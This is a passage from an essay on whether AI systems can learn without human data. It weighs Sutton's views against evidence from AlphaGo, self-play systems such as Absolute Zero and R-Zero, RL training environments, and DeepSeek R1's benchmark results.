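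DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero compares a network trained to predict human moves with one of the same design trained by self-play. The network trained on human moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-trained one overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Reasoning models do not stop at imitation, however, so AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel. It started from human games and then used much the same reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, which beat it by 89 games to 11. The human games were not the only difference, because Master also relied on hand-built features of the board. The match shows that Go programs do not need human data, but it does not show how much the data held Master back.

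One reply to Sutton uses the same precedent to argue that human text is a starting aid, as human games were for AlphaGo, and that researchers will drop it once they know how. On this view, reasoning models are at the AlphaGo stage, and Sutton is right that AI systems will eventually learn without human text but wrong to call starting with it a mistake.

Another reply is that text is necessary, not a temporary aid, because language lacks the feature of Go that made learning from scratch possible. When two Go players choose moves at random, one of them still wins, so even the first game of self-play provides a learning signal. But a network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce the five-token answer to a mathematics problem only about once in 10^25 attempts. R1-Zero's entire training run had 5.3 million attempts, so a network without pretraining would have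 no successes to learn from. In the interview, Patel gave Sutton this reason for starting with a language model. Sutton answered that prior knowledge has to be about some truth, and that a language model's setting contains none. That may be right for conversation, but it does not apply to problems with a right answer, which is where developers use the method.

An agent might still build up to mathematics from simpler tasks that give a signal from the start, much as a child does. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying something of this kind. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, one of its investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it plans a system with "No pre-training. No imitation". *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), by an investor at Lightspeed, which also backs the company, presents this approach as the next step in a decade of removing human assumptions from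 AI. Sutton's design, OaK, has an agent invent its own subproblems and learn skills for solving them. He said at a conference in July 2026 that it could not yet be fully built, as the journalist 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. A self-taught program has already won at Go, but the system that is supposed to overtake language models in language and mathematics is still a plan.

If human data is only a starting aid, its advantage should shrink as reinforcement-learning compute grows, even before it disappears. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the advantage grew instead. Models trained on more human games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But these models were tiny, far below AlphaZero's scale, and human games are known to be unnecessary for mastering chess given enough compute. The result may therefore be better evidence that human data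 can keep its advantage over a long stretch of scaling than that it keeps it permanently.

### Models that set their own problems

Some systems have already dropped part of the human contribution. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, a single language model both invents programming tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, work back to an input that would give it, or reconstruct the program from examples. If the solver's average success rate on a task is s, the reward for having proposed it is

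1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1

so a task that the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This keeps practice near the edge of the model's ability, much as an equally strong opponent does in self-play.

The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 5 points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests, without using human-written training problems. The mathematics gain calls for some caution because Qwen models have also improved on mathematics tests when trained with random rewards. A Llama model of similar size gained only about 3 points overall.

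The system also addresses one of Sutton's complaints about synthetic data, since no person decides which problems to generate. People did choose the three kinds of task and supply the interpreter, which matters most because it checks answers independently of the model. R-Zero, another 2025 system, lacked such a check. It had one copy of a model write mathematics questions for a second copy and treated the second copy's majority answer as correct. As the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% by the third round.

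Both systems begin with a pretrained model, as does the 2026 self-play work whose fitted curve approached a finite ceiling. They no longer use human-written problems, but they still depend on human text. The examples in Silver and Sutton's essay also depend on it. DeepSeek's "self-generated data" consisted of a pretrained model's attempts at about 80,000 problems that already had answers. AlphaProof's practice problems came largely from about a million that people had written in ordinary language, which a separate network translated into Lean.

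### Who supplies the tasks

Outside mathematics and code, people still have to build most of the environments in which models practice. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes a training environment as a task, a harness through which the model acts, and a rubric for grading. People have to write these separately for each domain, such as tax law or chip design. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview with Sutton, advertised such environments and the "massive network of subject-matter experts" who help make them. If each new domain needs its own experts, progress depends on their time, which is the kind of dependence Sutton warned about in 2019. However, the experts specify only what counts as success and leave the method to the model.

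Silver and Sutton answer that the world provides many rewards that nobody has to write. Their examples include costs, error rates, sales and health measurements. They propose that a network combine such signals according to what a user wants, so that a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning.

One difficulty with the proposal is that more compute doesn't speed up experience that has to be gathered in the real world. A verifier can score 16 attempts at a mathematics problem almost at once, but nobody can give the same patient 16 different diets over the same six months. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay and mention it as a possible brake on AI's self-improvement. A simulator would remove the delay, but Sutton regards simulators of the world as hopelessly small. AlphaZero improved so reliably with compute because its simulator was perfect, since the rules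 of chess fully specify the game. Mathematics and code are the other large domains where gathering experience requires little except computation. Sutton's claim about learning is therefore most likely to hold there, and these are also the domains where reasoning models have advanced most.

Agents that use software fall in between. They get clear feedback, such as whether a program runs or a booking goes through, and copies of an agent can practise in parallel. Sutton seems to see promise in such agents. The journalist 金 (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that Sutton, in a July 2026 press interview, was disappointed that the industry had spent years on human data after AlphaZero, but called the arrival of agents a turning point that reopens the path of learning from experience.

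### Transfer to tasks without a clear check

Developers would need fewer environments if practice on checkable problems also made models better at everything else. Sutton doubts that this will happen, because he thinks current methods cannot reliably produce good generalisation.

The evidence is mixed. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other areas. When the team trained one Qwen model on mathematics alone, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. This is some evidence against Sutton's view that researchers, not algorithms, are responsible for good generalisation, although people chose the algorithm and tests in other subjects usually still have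 answer keys.

DeepSeek's results for successive versions of R1 are more relevant to the question because they include AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, two tests in which another language model judges replies to open-ended requests.

| Stage of R1's training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on reasoning | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 |
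| Before the final stage | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the final stage | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised one score by 5.7 points and lowered the other by 3.8. The final stage, which added rewards from models trained on human preferences, raised them by 25.5 and 16.7 points. Some of that gain may be due to style, since the judges are language models that favor some styles over others. But the large improvement on open-ended requests came only when DeepSeek trained on such requests directly, using those reward models.
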